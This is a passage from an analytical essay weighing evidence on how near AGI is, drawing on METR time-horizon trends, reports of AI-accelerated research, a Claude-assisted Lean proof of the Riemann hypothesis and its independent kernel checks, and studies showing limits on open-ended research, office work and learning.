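| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluation) | At least 16 hours |

The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months. Published doubling times differ because analysts use different start dates. In January METR calculated 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates from Anthropic and from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, were about four months. Starting in 2024 is right if the pace changed that year, but it leaves fewer models in the calculation, so one unusually strong release can shift the result.

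The 80% horizon matters more to anyone who wants to hand work over to a model. On METR's curve it equals h × (1/4)^(1/b), so with b = 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found roughly that ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly eleven to one. Between those two models the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. The 50% horizon therefore overstates how quickly models became dependable over that period, although the UK institute's estimate suggests that the 80% horizon has since been doubling about every four months too.

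By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in the suite, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is longer than any task tested, and a few lucky or unlucky attempts can move the estimate by many hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next major update, appeared on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that should take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. METR estimated the human times for the added tasks, so the unit of measurement is less reliable for long tasks than it was when people had been timed on every task.

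The trend seems to have continued after the change. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claims that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. This is a second-hand report of a press account, so it deserves less weight than METR's own tables.

### Two other measures

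Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model gives each AI system an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a system scores higher the more its ability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch estimates all of these values together, which lets it compare systems that were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, and no score on the index corresponds to AGI.

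GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch reports for the period since September 2024. Progress on this measure sped up in 2024 and has been steady since.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, rose much more suddenly. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems, and 14 months later Astra solved 97.6%. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set in June 2026, so the scores before and after are not strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain such a large rise. Astra later solved the last problem that no AI system had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated,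 meaning that it can no longer distinguish between strong models. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster.

A jump like that on one test can happen even when ability grows steadily. If success rises with ability along an S-shaped curve, as METR and Epoch both assume, a model well below a test's difficulty scores near zero and one well above it scores near 100%. A few months of ordinary progress can take a developer's models across the steep part of the curve, so the slower, composite measures are a better guide to the pace of progress.

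### Extending the line

Getting from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours would require about 3.4 doublings (log₂(167 ÷ 16)). How long that takes depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date, counting from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | January 2027 |
| Four months | 14 months | May 2027 |
| Seven months | 24 months | March 2028 |

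The slowest of these rates still gives a horizon of a month by early 2028. The argument's main strength is that using the slowest rate instead of the fastest delays that date by only 14 months. An error in the starting point matters even less, since a true horizon of 8 hours in March 2026 would add just one doubling. If Astra did reach a 40-hour week in September, that was 1.3 doublings in about six months, a pace between the four-month and seven-month doubling times.

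This arithmetic doesn't explain why the trend should continue. Exponential growth in a technology stops when some input runs out, and developers have been increasing their spending on chips at a rate that no economy can sustain for long. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR looked for such limits inside Anthropic this autumn and found no sign of a serious slowdown in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR added that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work and that it was not confident in the conclusion. Twelve months roughly covers the two faster rows of the table, but not a forecast that needs the trend to hold until 2030.

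### When AI does the research

Growth could also speed up. Developers use their models to build the next ones, and if the models make the research faster, each doubling should take less time than the last.

AI developers report that their models do a growing share of AI research and development. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. All of these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of the work Claude led. At OpenAI,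 a person still had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. The share of code is also a poor measure of how much faster development has become, since a model may write a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

METR has provided something closer to an independent check. In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release to see whether it would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, but it had only ten business days of access and used five tasks. In a much deeper investigation from 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere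 from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but with a lot of uncertainty.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, on the ground that it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take METR's word for more than METR would like. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they probably did not just find what they were looking for. The finding also fits with the steady Epoch index. Zvi points out that the public models alone can be read as showing no change of pace, apart from a jump at Mythos, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. The best evidence of acceleration therefore comes from systems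 that outsiders cannot test.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers. In informal polls in October, some estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster worker doesn't make a whole company faster by the same factor. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, the overall speedup is

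1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If half the work goes twelve times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the overall speedup is only about 1.85. The example is invented, but it shows that an employee's answer of a 12-fold speedup and METR's answer of a 2-fold speedup could both be honest.

To see what acceleration does to the extrapolation, suppose that each doubling takes a fraction r of the time of the last. If the first takes T months, then n doublings take

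T × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

With T = 4 and r = 0.9, the 3.4 doublings to a working month take 12 months instead of 14. The saving is small at first but becomes enormous over a longer period, because the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 40 months. The fear of a sudden takeoff rests on this reasoning, although nothing physical behaves that way, and experiments that need weeks of computing would slow the process long before then.

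A doubling time measured in 2026 already includes any speedup from using models in research that year. Halving the four-month figure because research now goes twice as fast would count that speedup twice. Acceleration shortens the forecast only if the models' contribution keeps growing.

### The Riemann hypothesis

All of these measurements use prepared tasks, so they don't show whether AI can solve problems that nobody knows how to solve. In mathematics it now seems able to, and the best evidence is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

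Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to all other complex numbers except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to x never strays from a standard smooth estimate by more than a constant times √x × log x, which is about as regular as primes could be. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof since 2000.

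AI systems had been getting closer to settling the Riemann hypothesis for months. In August Anthropic published a partial result from Claude, which had been asked to settle the hypothesis but couldn't. In October an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through the proof.

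On Friday 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website. He believed that he had, "working with Claude, discovered a proof" of the Riemann hypothesis and of its generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. According to Mint (2026), he made the discovery late on 15 November and then asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce it, because Anthropic was about to list its shares. Some mathematicians elsewhere were suspicious of the timing. Geekweek's *Wyścig o milion dolarów z AI. Matematycy wątpią w sens dalszej pracy* (2026) reports that Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal linked it to a fall in the company's valuation the day before. In the note, Alpöge rejects any such link.

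By his account, Alpöge chose the strategy, which derives from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method builds an auxiliary function that has a zero of high multiplicity at every point one wants to count. A function of limited size can have only so many zeros, and a zero of multiplicity 10 counts as ten, so the higher the multiplicity, the fewer points there can be. The obstacle is that mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating, and whole numbers can't be differentiated.

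Alpöge looked for a substitute in a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each link imitating one more unit of multiplicity. He writes that he found the two ideas to combine and guided the work to the right setting. Claude proposed making the chain √X links long for a sum over the prime powers up to X, a step he thinks will astonish other mathematicians. Claude also did most of the technical work in areas where Alpöge says he is not an expert. He writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

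Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a press report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* likewise says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. Alpöge had planned to attack the problem since his student days. The account is candid, but all of it comes from one participant, who works for the company that sells Claude and had Claude compile the timeline of the discovery. No outsider has examined who contributed what.

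### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released 175,187 files, about 17 million lines in all, instead of a conventional paper. The files are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel, which doesn't use a language model, checks a Lean proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

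Hindustan Times, reporting on the announcement, noted that Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of a file, but not that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addressed this a day later. Number theorists had already vetted the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Volunteers put that definition in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. The communities ran these checks on an inert copy so that malicious code hidden in the files could not interfere.

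Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. He searched the files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, compiled every module and replayed each one through Lean's kernel. He also had nanoda, an independently written kernel, check the 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend. He found no errors, and the five theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Although Rubinstein ran the check with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, the kernels determined the result. He has published the scripts, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT reached the same result. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the theorems cover Dirichlet L-functions but not the broader classes of L-function for which mathematicians make the same conjecture.

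On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, with a more readable edition of about 300,000. Rubinstein compiled the compact edition and replayed it through Lean's kernel, as he had with the original. He then ran a tool that compares the five theorems with a reference file and submits the proof to six kernels. The run took five hours, and all six kernels accepted the proof. Most of the original 17 million lines were therefore unnecessary, as Alpöge had suspected. The best-known claim of a flaw came from Jennifer Nielsen, who says she is a graduate student in physics. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) reports that her claim spread widely among AI sceptics while the experts' checks continued to hold up. For the proof to be wrong, separate programs would now have to contain a strange combination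 of errors.

The proof still lacks an account that people can read. Alpöge warns that his own summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense", and an expert told Quanta that only the Lean code made the note worth taking seriously. Alpöge first said the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives its length as 60,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide, but it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements and proves none of them outright. Two longer expositions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, follow the whole argument. AI systems did much of the writing, and no independent mathematician has fully reviewed either, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

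No journal has reviewed the proof either. Clay's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. On 22 November the institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Conrad supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, who released a rival draft the same day after almost 12 years of work without AI. Readers using AI have since found possible problems in Masullo's draft, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem*.

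These gaps matter a great deal to mathematicians, who want to know why the hypothesis is true. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told Geekweek that the proof gives him little for now, since he never doubted the result. The gaps matter less for judging the system's ability, because a checked proof of a problem nobody had solved in 167 years is an achievement even if nobody can follow it yet.

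It also came sooner than informed people expected. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Clay problem would fall by the end of the year. Anyone whose view of AI implied that such a proof was decades away should now revise that view, at least about mathematics. But an expert worked with Claude on the proof, so it doesn't show that a model would have chosen the right strategy alone. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* also notes that the announcement did not state which version of Claude he used.

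### Do the measures track general ability?

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew a much larger conclusion in a post reported by Anews. He argued that if AI could help with a problem that hard, what remains is mostly specialised knowledge, infrastructure and experiments, and AI may soon do AI research on its own. Understanding AI considers this possible, since improving a model involves a lot of mathematical optimisation. It also considers it possible that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

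Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and works best where software can check them easily, as it can for a program or a Lean proof. Benchmarks also need answers that are easy to check, so they draw on the same kinds of task that the training improves most. A rising score is therefore weak evidence of progress on work where nobody can tell quickly whether an answer is good. Naam makes this point in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and adds data from inside OpenAI. He writes that the length of real research task that OpenAI's systems can handle at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

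In one task in METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers did not find a single one useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. The first result especially weakens the case that AI will soon run its own research, because deciding what to measure is a large part of research. These are only two tasks, and METR's staff judged the designs themselves, but the results are some evidence against the claim that models have general ability.

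The Epoch index gives some support to the other side. A single ability number could not summarise so many benchmarks if progress in coding, science and mathematics were unrelated, so something fairly broad is improving. But nearly all of the benchmarks have answers that a program can mark, so the index can't show how broad the improvement is.

### How near would that be?

If the trend holds and a model reaches a 50% horizon of one working month in 2027, it would still fail half of the month-long tasks in METR's suite. If the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons were the same as Kwa and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its 80% horizon would be about 42 hours, or one working week. With the larger ratio of Claude Opus 4.5, it would be about 16 hours, or two working days.

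No common definition of AGI names a time horizon, so the argument must also assume how long a horizon is enough. Anthropic's description of powerful AI comes closest, because it mentions tasks that take weeks. A system with a one-month horizon would nearly meet that requirement for software, though it would fail too often for many employers. That horizon alone would not satisfy the rest of the description or the definition in OpenAI's charter, which covers much paid work that no program can grade. The extrapolation is a good reason to expect systems within a year or two that can carry out long, checkable technical projects with little help. Forecasting AGI from the same trend also requires assuming that judgment, which METR has only begun to measure, will improve at a similar rate.

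## What is the evidence that AGI is not near?

In tests, AI agents have done much worse on open questions and office work than on tasks with an answer key. Economists have found that programmers with AI tools write far more code but release only a little more software. Critics also point out how much data the models need and how little they retain. Most of this is good evidence that AGI has not arrived, but it is weaker evidence against AGI within a few years, because knowing what systems can't do today doesn't help much in predicting how soon they will be able to do it.

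### Open-ended research

Most tests of AI research skill ask an agent to improve a number, such as the training speed of a small model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the parts of research that have no such number, including choosing what to test and recognising a dead end. The study took one central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and because the papers were unpublished, it could not have memorised the findings or looked them up. Each paper's authors, who had already spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would.

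One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the tables a model was trained on. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for six days, with $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and open web access.

The graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "Reject" and a "Strong Reject". The engineering went better than expected. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents debugged their rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers almost unaided. Their first ideas were also reasonable, and close to the ones the human authors had started with.

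The agents lacked the judgment to develop those ideas. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no signal could work, which its grader called a "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers the agents could consult raised many of the objections the human graders later made, and the agents' in-house reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers ran over the conference's page limit.

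Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They published the graders' reviews in full, and the flaws in the AI's work are basic enough that bias probably didn't decide the outcome.

The model's age is a better objection. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They reran the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, and it found better data but failed in many of the same ways. Both models are older than Astra. In pilot runs without step-by-step reasoning, Opus 4.8 had produced much worse papers, so improving the system does improve the work.

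Most adults couldn't write a NeurIPS paper either, even if they had six years instead of six days. The rejections therefore only count against the claim that AGI has arrived if AGI means matching experts, as in Anthropic's description of powerful AI. They count against a forecast that AGI is imminent to the extent that the forecast relies on AI soon running AI research. Even that is uncertain, since Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of a developer's progress depends on open-ended questions and how much on steadily improving well-defined scores.

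OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers much more work and gives a similar picture. People intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, though OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the sessions and left out those with an unclear outcome. The figure also doesn't distinguish a one-line correction from an intervention that saved the task. But high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, even though OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. A system that was "highly autonomous", as OpenAI's charter uses the term, should need less supervision than that. However, success rates generally rose between January and July, and the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune describes as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI is in effect conceding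 that it doesn't have that ability yet and predicting that it will within 18 months.

### Office work

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a subset of OSWorld 2.0 tasks that work without internet access. This is a partial score, which averages the credit for each task, including unfinished ones. The binary score counts only fully completed tasks, so it can't be higher than the partial score and may be far lower. For example, a system that did 72.6% of every task would have a binary score of zero. The benchmark has 108 desktop workflows that take a person about 1.6 hours at the median, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) attributes the difficulty to long workflows that cross several applications and depend on specialised software, which are common features of office jobs.

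Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's failure to complete most of the test is evidence that AGI has not arrived, but the score more than doubled from one model to the next, which if anything suggests that AGI is near.

Independent tests by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, are less favorable to Astra. On the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra scored 61.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.9, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Live Science reports that Astra also ranked lower than its predecessor on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and did worse on customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning across long documents. It cost about 75% more per task on the general tests. On OpenAI's own test of finding items in very long texts, however, the score rose from 73.8% to 96.3%, so results on long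 documents depend on the task being tested.

Nearly identical scores for two successive models from one company are weak evidence about the whole field, particularly when a competitor scored higher. They do undermine the narrower claim that Astra was the first model to reach general intelligence, because such a leap should have moved a broad index of ability by more than 0.3 points.

### More code, a little more software

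If AI systems could already do most of a programmer's job, software companies should be releasing much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, when the tools were less common, and compared what happened next. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that complete an assigned task alone. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

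| Stage of production | Output as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The 180% rise in commits thus became a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the loss by weak links: people still have to review the code, decide what to release and launch it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human attention. To see how severe that is, take a single stage that weights AI output A and human effort H equally, with both starting at 1. Total output is then

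Y = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Making A infinite raises it by only 26%, because human effort hasn't changed. The equal weights are invented, but there is a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below 1.

Consumers seem to have gained even less. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. They can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet.

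Developers chose whether to adopt these tools, which could bias the comparison, although the pairs showed no difference in trend before adoption. The study also omits software that companies write for internal use, and it appeared in May, before the strongest current agents. Other estimates vary widely. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% slower, and other studies that found gains of 35–40%.

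The most important reply is that people are the bottleneck. A system that could review, decide and launch as well as a person would remove it, so the result shows that the tools in the study could not do all three that well. This is evidence against the claim that AGI, as OpenAI's charter defines it, has already arrived, but hardly any evidence that it is not imminent. The result mainly weakens arguments that infer progress from activity, such as those that cite the share of Anthropic's code written by AI.

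### Driving and household robots

Yann LeCun answered Musk's claim of superintelligence in a post that NDTV (2026) reproduces, pointing out that no car had reached level 5 (driving itself in all conditions). His complaint was mainly about learning. He wrote that Musk's companies have "billions of hours of training data", and that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

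Other users replied that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, and one called them superhuman. Commercial service is progress, and a level-5 car would have to handle conditions that many human drivers avoid. But commercial service doesn't answer LeCun's point about learning, because developing those cars took vastly more practice than a teenager needs. Another user gave a better reply, that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training. The teenager's 20 hours of practice build on a childhood of watching things move.

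LeCun's argument is a sound answer to Musk, because we would expect a superintelligence to be able to learn to drive. It is weaker against the claim that AGI is near, because several definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks. Self-driving software is also separate from the language models behind the AGI claims, so its failures are only indirect evidence about those models.

LeCun's argument against imminence is that AI needs world models, which are systems that learn how an environment behaves and predict the effects of actions. He told CNBC that he doesn't expect "generalized reliable agentic systems until they're based on world models", according to TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"*. If he is right, developers need a different kind of system, not just a larger one. But he runs AMI Labs, which has raised about $1.03 billion to build world models, so his forecast deserves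 the same skepticism as Huang's. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that larger models will stop improving soon, and calls the view that they will "just a hunch".

### How much data a model needs

Joscha Bach complains that an intelligent system shouldn't have to consume the whole internet. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 and perhaps a million times as many.

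One objection is that evolution trained people in advance. Dwarkesh answers that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes, so evolution can't have stored anything like a trained model in it.

A second objection is that words are only a small part of what a child takes in. Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* reports LeCun's own estimate that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at roughly 2 megabytes a second, has received around 100 terabytes through the eyes. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens of three bytes each has received about 60 terabytes. By this count the child has had more data than the model, which supports LeCun's case for learning from the physical world but makes his 20-hour comparison misleading. Dwarkesh replies that people who are blind or deaf miss much of that data and are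 no less intelligent. His reply is strong for any one sense, but a blind child still learns a great deal by touch and movement.

Larger models do learn more from each token, so developers might hope to close the gap by building bigger ones. Dwarkesh argues that they can't, using the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to the prediction error, or loss, of language models:

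L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. When a developer divides a fixed computing budget between N and D in the best way, the A term equals β ÷ α times the B term. An infinitely large model would have no A term at all, so it could reach the same loss with the data cut by a factor of

(1 + β ÷ α)^(1/β)

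With the fitted values of about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, the factor is roughly 8.5. Dwarkesh puts it at about ten. Both numbers are far smaller than 50,000. The formula applies to one way of training models to predict text, so a new method could do better, but the result is evidence against the view that size alone will produce human-like learning.

Dwarkesh recognises that it is less clear whether this inefficiency matters for AGI. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses, so a model that learns very slowly can still be profitable at common tasks. The inefficiency matters for work that nobody can prepare the model for. Astra worked out unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the median person, which suggests that a trained model can also learn quickly within a session. Poor sample efficiency therefore counts against the arrival of AGI only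 if the definition of AGI covers how a system learns, or if the system can't pick up new work when it needs to.

### What a model keeps

Developers usually freeze a model's adjustable values once training ends. After that, the model can learn only from the text in its context window, the limited amount it can read at once. By default it loses what it learned when the session ends, so it can't build up experience on the job as an employee does.

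OpenAI has given Astra an experimental way to keep notes when its context window fills up and to search earlier windows. This preserves facts about a project but may not build skill. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game repeatedly and could write down lessons from each game, but had not improved after 30 attempts.

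The obvious alternative is to keep training the model on its own experience, but new training alters the same values that store old skills and can erase them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, considers the problem "totally curable" with a method he helped develop, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has co-founded a company to build agents that never stop learning, so he has reason both to stress the problem and to be optimistic about solving it.

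Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, also said in May that the ability to learn from experience was still missing, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). The same article reports that his colleague Demis Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within five years. Both could be right if someone finds a fix in that time. The lack of lasting learning is probably the clearest evidence that AGI has not arrived, since Hendrycks and colleagues give such learning a tenth of their score and almost every job involves improving with experience. It would be evidence that AGI is not near only if a fix were likely to take many years, which nobody has shown.

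### Tasks that a program can check

Suppose a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts. If a proof checker such as Lean tests every attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^k

which is over 99% for k = 500. The checker discards the 495 or so failures for the price of some computing, and nobody has to read them.

Suppose a company asks the same model for a marketing plan, and again 1% of its attempts are good. Five of 500 plans would be worth using, but the company has no quick way to find them. A judge who recognises every good plan and wrongly approves 5% of the bad ones would approve about 30 plans, 25 of them bad. Generating more plans wouldn't improve that proportion. It matters more to the company how often the model's first attempt is good, and you can't tell how often from a result that has passed a proof checker.

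Checking helps even more with long tasks. If a job has 100 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the whole job less than once in 10³⁰ attempts. If a program can check each step before the next begins, the model needs only about 200 attempts at individual steps to finish. This is one way a system can complete a very long formal proof and still be unreliable at an afternoon of unchecked work.

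A checker also improves the model, because reinforcement learning can reward the attempts that pass. Dwarkesh notes that the model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at one task. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so developers also pay human experts to write examples.

Alpöge and Claude still had to choose a promising route to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean can check whether an intermediate result is true but not whether it is useful. The proof is very good evidence of mathematical ability, but much weaker evidence of general ability, because a manager, a nurse or a negotiator rarely gets to discard 499 attempts.

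The line between the two kinds of work can move. Developers already pay experts to write marking guides for legal and financial tasks, and AI reviewers might one day check research as Lean checks proofs. The AI reviewers in the Kirgis study rejected both papers they were given, but both were weak, so the study doesn't show whether they would have recognised a good one. Human reviewers are also unreliable. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them.

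The argument from checking somewhat weakens the case that AGI has arrived, but doesn't show that it hasn't. It also weakens any forecast that rests mainly on mathematics and code. How much depends on how quickly developers can build reliable checks for other work. Hiring and company strategy will be among the hardest cases, because the result of a decision can take years to appear and a model can't make a thousand attempts in the meantime.

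## What do illegal chess moves show?

A short program can instantly check whether a chess move is legal. The rules fill a few pages and appear many times in the text that developers use to train models. So when a model moves a bishop through a pawn, it has clearly made a mistake, and nobody can blame the mistake on an obscure rule.

Playing legally is also separate from playing well. Software that picks at random among the legal moves never breaks a rule but plays terribly, and a model can play very well before it makes an illegal move. *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* describes a game in which its author, a strong amateur, had the worse position against OpenAI's o4-mini when the model hallucinated after 15 moves and the game ended. Grok 3, from xAI, lasted four moves.

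The best models now rarely make an illegal move when they are given the current position, but they make many more when they are given only a list of the moves so far. This is good evidence that they track a changing situation unreliably, but weaker evidence for the popular conclusion that they have no internal model of the board.

### What a legal move requires

Chess players name each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row. One common notation writes a move as the starting square followed by the destination, so e2e4 takes whatever stands on e2 to e4. To choose a legal move from a list of such moves, a model has to:

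1. rebuild the position by playing through every move in order;
2. find the piece it wants to move and confirm that it belongs to the right side;
3. apply the movement rule for that kind of piece;
4. check that nothing blocks the path and that no piece of its own stands on the destination;
5. check that the move doesn't leave its own king under attack.

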